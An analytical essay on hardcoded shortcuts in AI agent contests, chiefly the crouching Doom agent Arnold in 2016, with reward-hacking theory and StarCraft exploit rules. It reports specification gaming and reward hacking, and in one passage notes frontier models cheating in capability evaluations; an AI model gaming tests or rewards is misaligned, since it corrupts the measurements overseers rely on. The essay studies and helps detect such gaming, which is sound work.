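# Closing hardcoded shortcuts in agent competitions: rule design, banned actions and respawn penalties

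## What an agent contest measures and how a scripted action can win it

In an agent contest, the organisers choose a game and publish an interface to it. Entrants submit agents (also called bots), which are computer programs that observe the game and choose actions without human help. The organisers then run the agents, usually against one another, and rank them by score. Sometimes a single behaviour that a programmer wrote by hand raises an agent's score by more than everything the agent learned in training. Such a behaviour is a hardcoded shortcut: it is easy to write, gives a large advantage and does not use the ability the organisers set out to test. The organisers then have to decide whether this is a problem and, if so, whether to remove the action from the game, ban it in the rules, or change the game so that the action helps less.

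*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes this problem in the first Visual Doom AI Competition, in 2016, where one entry crouched constantly. For 2017, the organisers disabled crouching and made killed players wait ten seconds before returning.

According to Togelius (2016), in *How to Run a Successful Game-Based AI Competition*, researchers run such contests mainly to benchmark algorithms and to attract newcomers to the field. If an agent trained with one algorithm beats an agent trained with another on the same game and hardware, readers will take the result as some evidence for the winning algorithm. A hardcoded shortcut undermines this benchmarking because a margin that comes from a line of script is evidence about the script rather than the algorithm.

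What counts as a good entry depends on the contest. The 2026 IEEE Conference on Games, according to its *Competitions* page, includes a shooting game in which an agent wins by passing for a human and a fighting game that admits only agents driven by large language models. Entrants in the fighting game may adapt the models through prompts or further training. A third contest, on generating settlements in Minecraft, accepts any form of AI. A program made of hand-written rules would be an ordinary entry in the Minecraft contest but ineligible for the fighting game.

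### The Doom contest

Doom is a first-person shooter from 1993, a game in which the player sees a three-dimensional world through the eyes of an armed character. The computer-controlled opponents in games of this type usually read the map and the other players' positions straight from the game's internal data, which no human player can do. Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski wanted to encourage bots that act only on visual information. They also wanted to see how far visual reinforcement learning had come. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error: the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.)

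Entrants could train their agents however they liked, including on their own maps and with extra data such as labels for every visible object. During the contest, an agent received only the screen image and the figures a human player would see, such as health and ammunition. The game ran in real time at 35 frames per second, so an agent that reacted too slowly missed frames.

The contest had two tracks. Track 1 used a single map that entrants knew in advance, with a rocket launcher as the only weapon, while Track 2 used maps that no entrant had seen. Every match was a ten-minute deathmatch in which each player fought all the others and returned to the game after being killed. In 2016 each track had twelve matches, and the organisers ranked agents by frags, meaning opponents killed minus suicides. F1 won Track 1 with 597 kills and 38 suicides, for 559 frags. Ivomi came last with 149 kills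 and 727 suicides, for −578 frags. A rocket that hits a nearby wall can easily kill whoever fired it. An agent lost no frags when an opponent killed it. The organisers also published frags per death, which came to 1.35 for F1 with its 413 deaths, but this figure did not affect the ranking.

Before the first edition, Kotaku Australia quoted the contest's rules, which let entrants use any technique to develop a controller. The organisers encouraged machine learning but did not require it, so an agent built entirely from hand-written rules would have been legal.

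### Trained policies and hardcoded actions

A policy is a function that takes the current situation and returns a probability for each action the agent could choose next. *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (Wu and Tian, 2017) describes F1's policy. Its input was the four most recent frames, an enlarged copy of the centre of each, and the agent's own health and ammunition. Its output was a probability for each of six actions: move forward, left or right, turn left or right, and attack. During training, the agent received +1 for a kill and −1 for a death, with smaller rewards or penalties for events such as picking up ammunition or losing health. Whenever an action led to more reward than the agent had predicted, the training algorithm made that action more probable in similar situations. Training took several days. If F1 turned towards an enemy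 on the left, it did so because turning had led to more reward during training, not because anyone had written an instruction to turn.

A hardcoded action is one that the programmer fixes directly, and F1 had some too. After training, Wu and Tian added rules that processed the network's output. If the network produced several left turns in a row, a rule replaced the keystrokes with a faster, mouse-like turn. Other rules detected when the agent was stuck, for instance walking into an obstacle, and freed it.

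Most of the strong Doom entries mixed learned and scripted behaviour in this way. IntelAct, which won Track 2 in 2016, learned everything except which weapon to use, which was scripted by hand. In 2017 Marvin had a handcrafted aiming routine that took over when the network was unsure, the two Arnold agents ran straight ahead after standing still for about a second, and YanShi followed manual rules for scanning its surroundings and dodging. An organiser therefore can't conclude much from the presence of a script. An agent with a rule that frees it from a corner, which is a rare failure, still needs its training to win, whereas a shortcut is itself the reason an agent wins. An organiser can distinguish the two only if someone compares the agent with and without the script, as Wu and Tian did by also evaluating a version of F1 that lacked the added rules.

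### What a specification gap is

Let Q be the quality that the designers care about and R the score that the rules compute. In the Doom contest R was frags. Q was something like skill at playing from the screen image, and nobody computed it; had the organisers been able to, they could have ranked the agents by Q and saved themselves the trouble. Call a strategy available if the game lets an entrant use it. A specification gap exists when there are two available strategies, s and t, such that

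R(s) > R(t) and Q(t) > Q(s).

Strategy s scores higher than t, but t is better at what the contest is meant to measure. A strategy that gains by using such a gap, as s does, is an exploit.

A script can put the weaker of two otherwise honest agents ahead, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts could grade skill from 0 to 100. Entry A has a skill of 60 and scores 200 frags. Entry B, which is better trained, has a skill of 70 and scores 230, so the scores rank the two correctly. A's developer then adds one line that holds down a single key for the whole match. A's score rises to 270, but its skill stays at 60. For simplicity, assume B's numbers don't change. A now beats B by 40 frags, although B is still the better player by 10 points. With the scripted A as s and B as t, both inequalities hold.

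Comparing A with its earlier version would not have revealed this. The two versions differ in frags but have the same skill, so they do not meet the definition. A's author can truthfully say the script did not make the agent worse. But the script harms B and anyone who uses the ranking to learn which training method works.

Reinforcement learning researchers have a name for the same condition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study what happens when a program optimises a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

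J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Put the contest score in place of one function and the designers' quality in place of the other, and this is the specification gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as the canonical definition.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and the bedroom is harmless, because the reward never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to their true worth. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing and is worth 2. Coarse scoring can also be safe or unsafe. A flat reward of 1 per room is safe if the attic,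 bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, since the attic and bedroom together then earn more than the kitchen but are worth less. A frag count is coarse in this way because it gives one point per kill, regardless of who the victim was or how much skill the kill took.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for all practical purposes, organisers cannot pick a score without gaps. If agents may randomise freely, two reward functions have no gap between them only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

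In the simplest case, suppose the score R and the quality Q agree on which strategy is best and which is worst, and some agents choose randomly between the two before the match, with fixed odds. A third strategy might be worth as much as a 60 per cent chance of the best strategy when measured in frags, but only as much as a 40 per cent chance when measured in quality. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of playing the best strategy then loses to the third strategy on frags but beats it on quality. R and Q avoid such disagreements only if every strategy sits at the same point on both scales, in which case R is as good a measure as Q.

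For a finite list of policies, some imperfect but harmless score does always exist, but organisers normally fix the score before they know what entrants will submit. The theorems also concern one agent in a fixed environment, so they apply to a contest only if the opponents' behaviour is treated as fixed.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked. An organiser should therefore expect gaps and worry about how easily an entrant can reach them. Entrants will probably find an exploit that only requires holding down a key, but may never find one that requires superb play.

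### Rule-breaking, exploits and surprising play

People use the word "cheating" for several things that call for different responses from an organiser.

An agent that read its opponents' positions from the game's memory would have broken the written rules of the Doom contest, however well or badly it played. The organisers could have settled any dispute by pointing to the text.

An entrant can exploit a gap in a contest's design without breaking any rule, as many did in the 2021 NetHack Challenge. NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the depths and bring it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers commonly train them on the in-game score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters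 for points. A contest can also ban an exploit that it allowed in an earlier year. Crouching broke no rule in 2016, but the 2018 rules on AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* page permit the available buttons "except for CROUCH".

Surprising play does not need a remedy, as a 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol illustrates. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, where convention called for the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have since taken up the idea. A Go match is scored by who wins, which is also what everyone cares about, so a move that improves the score also serves the purpose of the contest.

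But Q usually has no numerical value. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, place unexpected solutions on a spectrum with Move 37 at the desirable end, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two ends apart. Telling an exploit from a brilliant solution requires judging what the contest is for, and organisers who never wrote that down will have to decide after the fact.

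*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts a solution as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. NIST's *Background* page to the same work adds that a model can cheat without violating any explicit rule, because the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement. That standard suits someone who only wants a valid measurement. A contest organiser also has to be fair to entrants, and disqualifying someone who followed the published rules is different from disqualifying someone who broke them.

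### Who finds the gap

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" as another name for the same thing and divide the cases by remedy, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Designers generally have to change what they reward if the reward is flawed, and they have to fix the environment if it leaves something open that should be closed.

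An exploit in an agent contest fits these descriptions with one difference. In reward hacking the training process finds the gap: a search moves through candidate policies towards higher reward and arrives at a block-flipping policy that no one had in mind. In a contest the human author may find it, by reading the rules closely or knowing the game well, and then type it in. (Recent AI models also find gaps on their own during a test, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every capability evaluation that the British institute runs.)

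Krakovna and colleagues argue that specification gaming can be a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because it shows that an algorithm is strong enough to discover a new way to the stated objective. That defence does not extend to a scripted win, since the algorithm discovered nothing. A programmer can also script strategies that training cannot reach. F1's network chose among six actions, which did not include crouching because Wu and Tian had judged the remaining buttons less important. No amount of training would have made that network crouch, but a programmer could have added the crouch afterwards with a single rule.

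## Finding the shortcut in the results: constant crouching in the 2016 Doom contest

F1 could not crouch, but one of its rivals did so almost all the time. That rival was Arnold, which Devendra Singh Chaplot and Guillaume Lample, two students at Carnegie Mellon University, entered in both tracks. Arnold came second in both, and on Track 2 its opponents killed it only twice in two hours of play. According to Inverse's *Inside the One Bot A.I. Rebellion From Hell*, the main organiser, Wojciech Jaśkowski, explained that Arnold "was ducking most of the time and thus was hard to hit". (The organisers say the crouch was hardcoded, while one of the students said that Arnold had learned it.)

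### What a death cost in 2016

Nine agents entered Track 1. The software supported only eight players, so one agent sat out each of the first nine matches, and the two weakest sat out the last three. F1 and Arnold each missed one match and played for 110 minutes. The map was mostly tight spaces, where a rocket could kill an opponent by exploding against a nearby wall.

Seven agents entered Track 2 and played all twelve matches, four on each of three maps. They started with a pistol and could pick up better weapons. These maps were roomier, so accurate aiming mattered more.

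On both tracks, a killed agent respawned immediately, as far from the other players as possible, and nobody could hurt it for two seconds. F1 died 413 times in 110 minutes of play, about once every 16 seconds, but still won Track 1. The two-second protection after each death added up to nearly 14 minutes.

An agent killed by an opponent lost no frags and almost no playing time, so it gained little by staying alive, beyond keeping its position and whatever it had collected. Being hard to kill may have helped its ranking more, because it also kept rivals' scores down.

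### Why the other agents missed

Wydmuch and colleagues say crouching worked because no agent in 2016 could aim up or down, and because the other agents had probably never met a crouching player during training.

The dimensions of a Doom player show how much the lack of vertical aiming could matter. ViZDoom, the contest's software, runs on ZDoom, a modernised version of the original engine. According to ZDoom Wiki's *Classes:PlayerPawn*, a standing player is 56 map units tall by default, and attacks start 8 units above the middle of the body. ZDoom Wiki's *Crouching* adds that a crouched player has half the normal height. On flat ground this gives:

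- height at which a standing player's shots leave: 56/2 + 8 = 36
- height of a crouched player: 56/2 = 28
- height at which a crouched player's shots leave: 28/2 + 8/2 = 18

A level shot from a standing attacker, at a height of 36, passes 8 units above a crouched player's head. A crouched player's level shot, at a height of 18, hits a standing opponent well below the middle of the body. The third line halves the offset of 8 because the starting point of attacks scales with crouched height. According to Jarewill in *RailAttack Offset Reconfiguring*, a ZDoom forum thread, the figure of 36 applies to both bullets and rockets. So a crouching agent could directly hit standing opponents, but their level shots could not directly hit it.

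Crouching did not protect the player completely. An attacker standing on a floor between 8 and 36 units lower would hit the crouched player with a level shot. A rocket that flew overhead could still explode against the wall behind the player and kill with its blast.

The calculation also assumes that the game did not correct the shots vertically. By default, ZDoom automatically aims up or down at targets above or below the line of fire, though a server setting listed on the ZDoom Wiki turns this off for all players. The organisers' explanation depends on the same assumption, because agents that could not aim vertically would have had much less trouble if the game had done it for them.

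The original 1993 Doom had no crouching. ZDoom's developers added it in 2006, so anyone who built a contest on their engine got it too. An organiser who knew only the original game could easily have overlooked it.

### The 2016 results

Wydmuch and colleagues published every agent's kills, suicides and deaths. Crouching should have reduced the number of times opponents killed an agent, which equals deaths minus suicides. The table covers the leading agents on each track.

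| Track | Agent | Frags | Kills | Suicides | Deaths | Killed by opponents | Frags per death | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | 559 | 597 | 38 | 413 | 375 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| 1 | Arnold | 413 | 532 | 119 | 217 | 98 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 1 | Clyde | 393 | 476 | 83 | 509 | 426 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 1 | TUHO | 312 | 424 | 112 | 465 | 353 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 2 | IntelAct | 256 | 297 | 41 | 83 | 42 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
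| 2 | Arnold | 164 | 167 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 32.8 | 33.4 |
| 2 | TUHO | 51 | 73 | 22 | 77 | 55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The last two columns explain why two papers report different ratios for Arnold on Track 2. Wydmuch and colleagues give 32.8, whereas Chaplot and Lample (2017), in *Arnold*, give 33.40. Both are correct, because the organisers divided frags by deaths (164/5) and Chaplot and Lample divided kills by deaths (167/5). The difference comes entirely from Arnold's three suicides. On Track 1, where Arnold killed itself 119 times, the ratios are further apart, at 1.90 and 2.45.

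More than half of Arnold's deaths on Track 1 were suicides, so its total deaths overstate how often opponents killed it. Crouching does not protect an agent from a rocket it fires into a nearby wall.

The results from the two tracks also fit the explanation of why crouching worked. Opponents killed Arnold 98 times on Track 1, or 3.5 per cent of all agents' 2,836 kills there, but only twice on Track 2, or 0.3 per cent of 604. Track 1 had only rocket launchers and many walls close behind the target, so a rocket that missed a crouching player could often still kill it. On Track 2 the agents used rockets less and had more open space around them. The maps and most of the opponents also differed, so this is only weak support for the explanation.

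### How the shortcut shows up in the data

Arnold survived far better than its score would suggest. On Track 2, opponents killed IntelAct 21 times as often as Arnold, and killed every other agent even more often, yet IntelAct finished 92 frags ahead of Arnold. On Track 1, opponents killed F1 almost four times as often as Arnold, yet F1 finished 146 frags ahead. An entrant with an extreme secondary statistic and no matching lead in the main score is probably doing something the others are not, and the organisers should find out what.

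Arnold did not lead the rankings because deaths did not count. If the organisers had ranked agents by frags per death, Arnold would have won both tracks with an extreme score. Anyone looking only at the winner would then have seen an agent that seemed much better than the rest.

People who followed the contest from outside could easily have missed the crouching. Spice (2016), in *Computer Out-Plays Humans in "Doom"*, a university press release, called Arnold "the ultimate survivor" and said that it had learned to dodge shots. Engadget's *Facebook and Intel reign supreme in 'Doom' AI deathmatch* described Arnold's matches in detail and called its combination of two neural networks, one for exploring and one for fighting, the key to its success. Neither article mentions crouching, so a reader would have credited the training method with whatever part of the result came from it.

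An organiser with the logs and recordings of a contest can check for such cases as follows:

- Separate the times that opponents killed an agent from its suicides, and divide both by the number of matches it played. Opponents killed Arnold about 9 times per match on Track 1 and F1 about 34 times. The two have to be read together, since the last-placed Ivomi also had a low figure, about 14, but only because it killed itself some 91 times per match and left its opponents little chance.
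- Rank the entrants on every statistic the game records, and look at the distance between the most extreme entrant and the next one. Someone always comes first, so the rank alone means little.
- Look at the counts behind any striking ratio. Arnold's 33.4 kills per death on Track 2 rests on five deaths. A sixth would have brought it down to 27.8. That opponents killed it twice in twelve matches is a more solid fact.
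- Check that the totals agree. In these deathmatches every kill has exactly one victim, and on Track 1 the kills and the deaths caused by opponents both come to 2,836. On Track 2 both come to 604.
- Count how often each agent presses each button. ViZDoom can record a match and replay it later with the players' actions, so an organiser can measure the share of frames in which an agent crouched. A button that one agent holds down nearly all the time, and that nobody else uses, is worth investigating whatever the scores are.
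- Log movement and combat in more detail than the ranking requires. For 2017, the organisers extended the game engine to record average speed, number and accuracy of attacks, hits, damage taken and items collected. Chaplot and Lample say that crouching made Arnold much slower, so average speed might have given it away.
- Watch recordings of matches in which the unusual entrant is visible to its opponents. A figure of half the normal height, with rockets passing above it, is easy to recognise.

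The organisers recorded every 2016 match and published videos, so they could do most of this afterwards. They also offered three optional warm-up rounds before the contest, with published results and videos, but most entrants skipped them. To catch a shortcut before it affects the final, organisers need the actual entries to play in the warm-up rounds.

An extreme value justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that an agent used a shortcut. On Track 1 in 2017, Marvin took more hits than any other agent but died the fewest times, which looks at least as odd as Arnold's record. It survived because it collected far more health packs and armour than the others, including 272 pieces of armour when no other agent picked up more than 57. Finding and using items is part of playing Doom well, so the organisers had no reason to object.

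These checks will also miss some shortcuts. If a scripted action raises the main score directly, the agent using it wins by a large margin, as a much better trained agent would, and its survival or movement statistics may look ordinary. The button counts and recordings are then more useful than comparing ranks, because they show how the agent got its score.

### Was the advantage enormous?

Wydmuch and colleagues wrote that crouching gives "an enormous advantage over non-crouching players" when they explained the changes for 2017, which included a ban on crouching. The claim is plausible for survival but much less so for winning.

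Opponents killed Arnold only twice on Track 2, and the next-lowest count was 42. Arnold made 167 kills there, more than twice as many as third-placed TUHO, so it must have met its opponents fairly often rather than hiding from them.

The match-by-match scores from Poznan University of Technology, whose researchers ran the contest, do not show a similar advantage in frags. F1 and Arnold met in ten matches on Track 1. F1 scored more in nine of them, and Arnold won match 6 by 45 frags to 43. Over four matches on the third map of Track 2, Arnold died once and IntelAct died 12 times, but IntelAct scored 130 frags to Arnold's 53.

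Arnold did not clearly beat Clyde either. Each outscored the other in five of the ten matches they both played. Clyde's developer, Dino Ratcliffe, told Engadget that his computer's power supply had failed a day before the deadline and that Clyde had completed only about 40 per cent of its planned training. Wydmuch and colleagues doubt whether Arnold would finish ahead of Clyde again if the matches were repeated.

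Chaplot and Lample write that crouching made Arnold significantly slower, so it had more difficulty following enemies and aiming at them, and got fewer frags. They think that crouching probably raised Arnold's ratio of kills to deaths and that Arnold would be superior in a one-on-one match. This makes sense under the 2016 rules, which barely rewarded a better ratio but did reward the frags that Arnold probably lost by crouching.

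But crouching may have helped Arnold's ranking by lowering its rivals' scores. If opponents had killed Arnold on Track 1 as often as they killed F1, 375 times instead of 98, they would have shared 277 more frags. Clyde made about a fifth of the kills by Arnold's opponents, so its share would have been about 57. It finished only 20 frags behind Arnold, so on this rough calculation it would have taken second place and won €300 instead of €200.

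The calculation assumes that Arnold's score would have stayed the same. If Chaplot and Lample are right, a standing Arnold would have moved faster and scored more, perhaps enough to stay ahead. Nobody can tell from the published results which effect was larger, so crouching may not have improved Arnold's ranking.

The size of the effect on survival is uncertain too, because Arnold differed from its rivals in other ways besides crouching. Chaplot and Lample say they trained it to optimise the ratio of kills to deaths, so it may have fought more cautiously than agents trained for kills alone. That caution could also explain some of the missing frags. They also say Arnold learned to dodge rockets, but the organisers report that the agents made no attempt to dodge missiles. If the organisers are right, crouching probably accounts for more of Arnold's survival than Chaplot and Lample's description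 suggests.

A direct test of the effect of crouching would have one trained version of Arnold play the same opponents many times, with the crouch switched on in half of the matches. Nobody has published such a comparison. The later Arnold agents did not crouch, but they could also strafe (move sideways without turning) and no longer had a separate network for navigation, so comparing them with the 2016 agent would not isolate the effect of crouching. The organisers' collection of runnable agents, *Sample and Historical submissions for Visual Doom AI Competition 2017 at CIG2017* (2017), is of little help because it includes F1, IntelAct and Clyde from the 2016 contest but not Arnold.

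Arnold had extremely few deaths but no matching lead in frags, which was a good enough reason for the organisers to investigate. The gap in survival between Arnold and everyone else can fairly be called "enormous", but the evidence doesn't support using that word for the effect of crouching itself, or for its effect on Arnold's score.

### Doom agents since 2016

The weaknesses of the 2016 agents partly reflected the state of the field at the time. Wydmuch and colleagues judged that no entrant came close to human competence, although Chaplot and Lample report that Arnold outperformed average humans. By 2017 some agents could aim vertically, which would have made crouching less effective if the rules had still allowed it. One of the organisers could still beat all of the 2017 agents consistently, with some effort. In the 2018 multiplayer track, AIcrowd lists IntelAct, the 2016 winner, with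 95 frags over ten matches, behind the 2017 runner-up, which had 117.

*Gunner* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) builds directly on Chaplot and Lample's work. It keeps most of their reward scheme and the part of their network that detects enemies and items, but replaces the three-layer network that processed the image with a 15-layer one. It also changes how the agent explores new actions and estimates their value. During training, the agent gained 10 points for a kill and lost 10 for a death and 12 for a suicide, so a death cancelled out a kill, unlike in the 2016 ranking.

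Sun and Zhang tested Gunner and five other agents in 15-minute deathmatches with a rocket launcher, on a map with eight enemies. They averaged each agent's results over five matches. Gunner averaged 345 kills and 33 suicides, for 312 frags. It died 119 times, which gives 2.90 kills per death. An agent based on a deep recurrent Q-network, the type of network that Arnold used for fighting, scored 254 frags, with 2.11 kills per death.

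They also compared versions of their agent that differed in a single component. Nobody tested Arnold's crouch this way. With the deeper image network, an agent reached about 250 frags after roughly three million training iterations, while one with the older network was still below 200. With a different method for updating the network's weights, the agent reached the same final level, about 310 frags, in three million iterations instead of seven. The evidence for the full design is less clear. In the 15-minute matches, Gunner beat a version without the new exploration method by 312 frags to 294, but in a separate table of average scores that version is ahead by 202 to 170.

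Gunner's 312 frags are not comparable with Arnold's best of 45 in a ten-minute match. Arnold was competing with other teams' agents, and the top entrants in 2016 already coped easily with the opponents built into Doom. Sun and Zhang did not play Gunner against any of the 2016 entrants, so its results do not show where it would have finished in that contest.

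## Deciding whether an advantage should be closed

Arnold had broken no rule by crouching through its matches, so the organisers had to decide whether the contest itself was at fault. Wydmuch and colleagues say they banned crouching for 2017 because it gave a large advantage that a programmer could get by hardcoding a single key press. They add that an agent learning to crouch effectively on its own would "arguably be an achievement", but that this had not happened.

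### The organisers' argument

The argument starts from the purpose of the contest, which was to test play, and especially learned play, from the screen image. Constant crouching is not a response to that image, because the agent holds down one key whatever it sees. That holds even if the rules never required learning, as an entrant could reply.

The organisers also claim that crouching needs no learning. Their main point is that the game lets anyone get the advantage with one hardcoded key press. They had published videos of the 2016 matches, so any entrant could have copied the trick in 2017 by adding a line of code. The case for closing this advantage therefore doesn't depend on whether Arnold's crouch was scripted.

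The size of the advantage is the weakest part of the argument. Opponents rarely killed Arnold, but crouching may not have improved its ranking. The advantage also depends on what the other agents do, because two crouching agents on flat ground can hit each other with level shots. If every entrant had crouched in 2017, most of the protection would have disappeared and the contest would again have compared aim and movement, only at a slower pace. But every entrant would have had to hear about the trick and adapt to it, and an agent with better training could still have lost because its author hadn't watched the videos.

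Organisers should remove a large advantage that an entrant can get without the ability under test. This is a value judgement, and it would be hard to defend as a rule without exceptions, because removing something from a game usually makes the game worse in some way. Removing crouching did little harm, since the 1993 game didn't have it and agents that can't crouch are still playing Doom. Removing the rocket launcher to stop some other trick would have done much more harm.

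The remark about learned crouching is harder to interpret. An agent that learned to crouch constantly and one hardcoded to do so look the same in a recording, yet the organisers would admire the first and object to the second. This makes sense if the contest compares training methods, because the learned crouch is evidence that a method found something useful. It makes less sense as a judgement of play, since both agents win because their opponents can't aim down. The word "effectively" may matter here. An agent that ducked under fire and stood up to chase would be responding to the screen, and no one can script that by holding down a key.

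### Did Arnold learn to crouch?

In 2016 Chaplot told Inverse that "our agent learned to duck", making itself a smaller target. The magazine sided with him, writing that Arnold had discovered that it could crouch and worked out that crouching helped, and it criticised Jaśkowski for treating this as a simple trick. Wydmuch and colleagues, including Jaśkowski, later wrote that Arnold "hardcoded crouching".

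Chaplot was in a position to know, but his statement is one sentence in an interview, and people often say that an agent "learned" a behavior when they mean only that the agent does it. He had also worked on the network for exploring the map, while Lample worked on the one for fighting. The magazine cites no code or training records for its explanation of how Arnold discovered crouching, so the explanation adds little to Chaplot's statement.

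The organisers had the entrants' code because they ran every agent on their own machines, but they don't say whether they read the part that controlled crouching. They may have inferred from the matches that the crouching was scripted, and they had an interest in reaching that conclusion because they needed to justify a ban.

The most specific evidence is the code that Chaplot and Lample later released, which has several settings to choose before training an agent. One setting lists the actions the network can choose from, which by default are attacking, moving and turning. Crouching has a separate on/off switch with the comment "make the agent crouch". The switch for running has a similar comment ("make the agent run"), whereas the one for vertical aiming reads "allow the agent to look up and down". The person training the agent, rather than the network, therefore decides whether the agent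 crouches.

But this is the later version, with crouching switched off. The organisers list Theano as the framework for the 2016 agent and PyTorch for its 2017 successors, so the authors rewrote at least part of the program in between. The 2016 network could have had crouching among its actions, but this seems unlikely. The authors had little reason to add a crouch switch to an agent that was no longer allowed to crouch, so they probably carried the switch over from the older code.

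Arnold's rewards point the same way. Its exploring network earned reward for speed, and crouching made Arnold slower. A network that could choose would have had a reason to stand up whenever no enemy was in sight. The organisers' paper describes Arnold as crouching "constantly", which fits a switch better than a choice. (Jaśkowski's earlier phrase, "most of the time", leaves a little more room.)

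Arnold's developers probably scripted the crouch, though Chaplot may still have meant something true. The developers could have trained Arnold with the switch on and with it off, found that ducking helps, and kept the better version. Or the network could have trained with the switch on and learned to fight from a crouch. In either case, the network would not have learned through training when to crouch.

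Several things could settle the question:

- The 2016 source code would show whether crouching was one of the network's outputs. The trained network itself would help too, because its last layer has one output for each action or combination of actions it can choose.
- Replays of the matches would show when Arnold pressed the key. If it crouched from the first frame after every respawn and never stood up, it was almost certainly following a script. If it crouched more when an enemy was visible, something in the program was making a decision, although a programmer could have written that rule as well.
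- Training records would show how the behaviour developed. An agent that learns to crouch normally starts by doing so at random and then does it more and more.
- Someone could repeat the 2016 training several times with crouching available. This would show whether Arnold's method could learn to crouch, but not whether it had done so in 2016.

Most of this evidence is easy to collect at submission and hard to recover years later. An organiser who thinks the difference might matter should ask entrants to list every action the network does not choose, and keep the code.

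### Three objections to the ban

Other entrants also hardcoded behaviour. A hand-written rule made F1 move faster when it was not firing, and a script chose IntelAct's weapon. Each agent won a track in 2016, and the organisers banned neither behaviour. Arnold's developers could fairly ask why only their script was banned.

One answer is that these scripts gave a smaller advantage. Choosing a good weapon and moving quickly between fights both help an agent that can already find opponents and hit them, but neither puts the agent out of reach of a level shot.

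This answer depends entirely on the size of the advantage. A developer can, for example, make an agent run all the time by having it hold down one key, and the released Arnold code has a switch for this. Running needs no more learning than crouching does, and it surely helps, but nobody proposed to ban it. The organisers can justify treating the two differently only by arguing that crouching helps much more. That is plausible, but they published no comparison of any agent with and without either action. The objection doesn't defeat the ban, but it shows that the organisers relied on a quantity they hadn't measured.

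Banning crouching removed a reason for entrants to fix their agents' inability to aim up or down. If the organisers had kept crouching legal, the contest would have pushed the field towards a skill that every human player has.

Two agents gained vertical aiming in 2017, after the ban. Marvin, which won Track 1, had network outputs for aiming up and down and a handcrafted aiming routine. YanShi, the runner-up on Track 2, used a network to detect enemies and a handwritten routine to aim at them. These cases show that entrants still had a reason to add vertical aiming, but they are weaker evidence that agents would learn it, because programmers wrote part of the skill for both Marvin and YanShi.

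Aiming vertically in Doom has other uses. Human players fire rockets at an opponent's legs so that a rocket that misses will explode on the floor nearby. Wydmuch and colleagues note that no agent in 2017 did this. Perhaps more agents would have learned to look down if they had been losing to crouching opponents, but we can't know because no 2017 contest allowed crouching.

**A ban also forbids learned crouching.** The organisers said that learning to crouch effectively would be an achievement, but if Chaplot's account is right, they then made it impossible.

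If the organisers' account is right, the ban ruled out nothing that any entrant had yet achieved. It did rule out a possible future result, which is a real loss in a contest about learning. But an exemption for learned crouching would have been easy to abuse. An entrant who knew that crouching worked could have given the agent a small reward for every second it spent crouched. The agent would then have learned to crouch, but the idea would have come from the entrant, just as it does when crouching is hardcoded.

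The objection about other scripts seems to me the most serious of the three, because it applies to what the organisers knew at the time, while the other two concern what agents might have learned later. Overall, the ban was reasonable because crouching was easy to copy and easy to remove, and leaving it in would have made the 2017 results harder to interpret.

### StarCraft: lists of permitted tricks

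StarCraft is a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. Most bots entered in StarCraft contests follow hand-written rules, so organisers have no reason to object to hardcoding itself, but they still have to deal with tricks that exploit faults in the game.

AIST's (2018) rules for the third season of its StarCraft tournament permit nine named tricks and forbid all other bugs and exploits. A bot may use the "mineral walk", in which workers slip past other units on their way to gather minerals, but not the "gas walk" to get through a blocked entrance. It may stack flying units but not ground units, and the organisers warn that they watch stacked siege tanks very carefully. A bot that attempts a forbidden exploit faces disqualification, though the penalty for stacking tanks may be only the loss of the match.

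The rules don't explain why some tricks are allowed and others banned. Mineral walking and gas walking are similar enough that treating them differently seems to reflect custom rather than a measurement of how much each one helps. Custom is still useful because entrants know in advance what they may do, and a newly discovered trick is illegal until someone adds it to the list of allowed tricks. In the Doom contest, by contrast, whatever the game allowed was legal until the organisers removed it.

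AIST also bans bots from getting information that a player shouldn't have. For example, a bot may not switch on the full map or use the game's player ID numbers to work out where its opponent starts. These bans protect the test much as the Doom contest's rule limiting bots to the screen image does.

To enforce these rules, AIST requires source code with every entry, may review it, and forbids entrants to obscure it deliberately. With such a rule, the Doom organisers could have answered the question about Arnold from its source code. But AIST also requires every competitor to consent to any rule change or exception, so an entrant who benefits from a gap in the rules can veto its closure.

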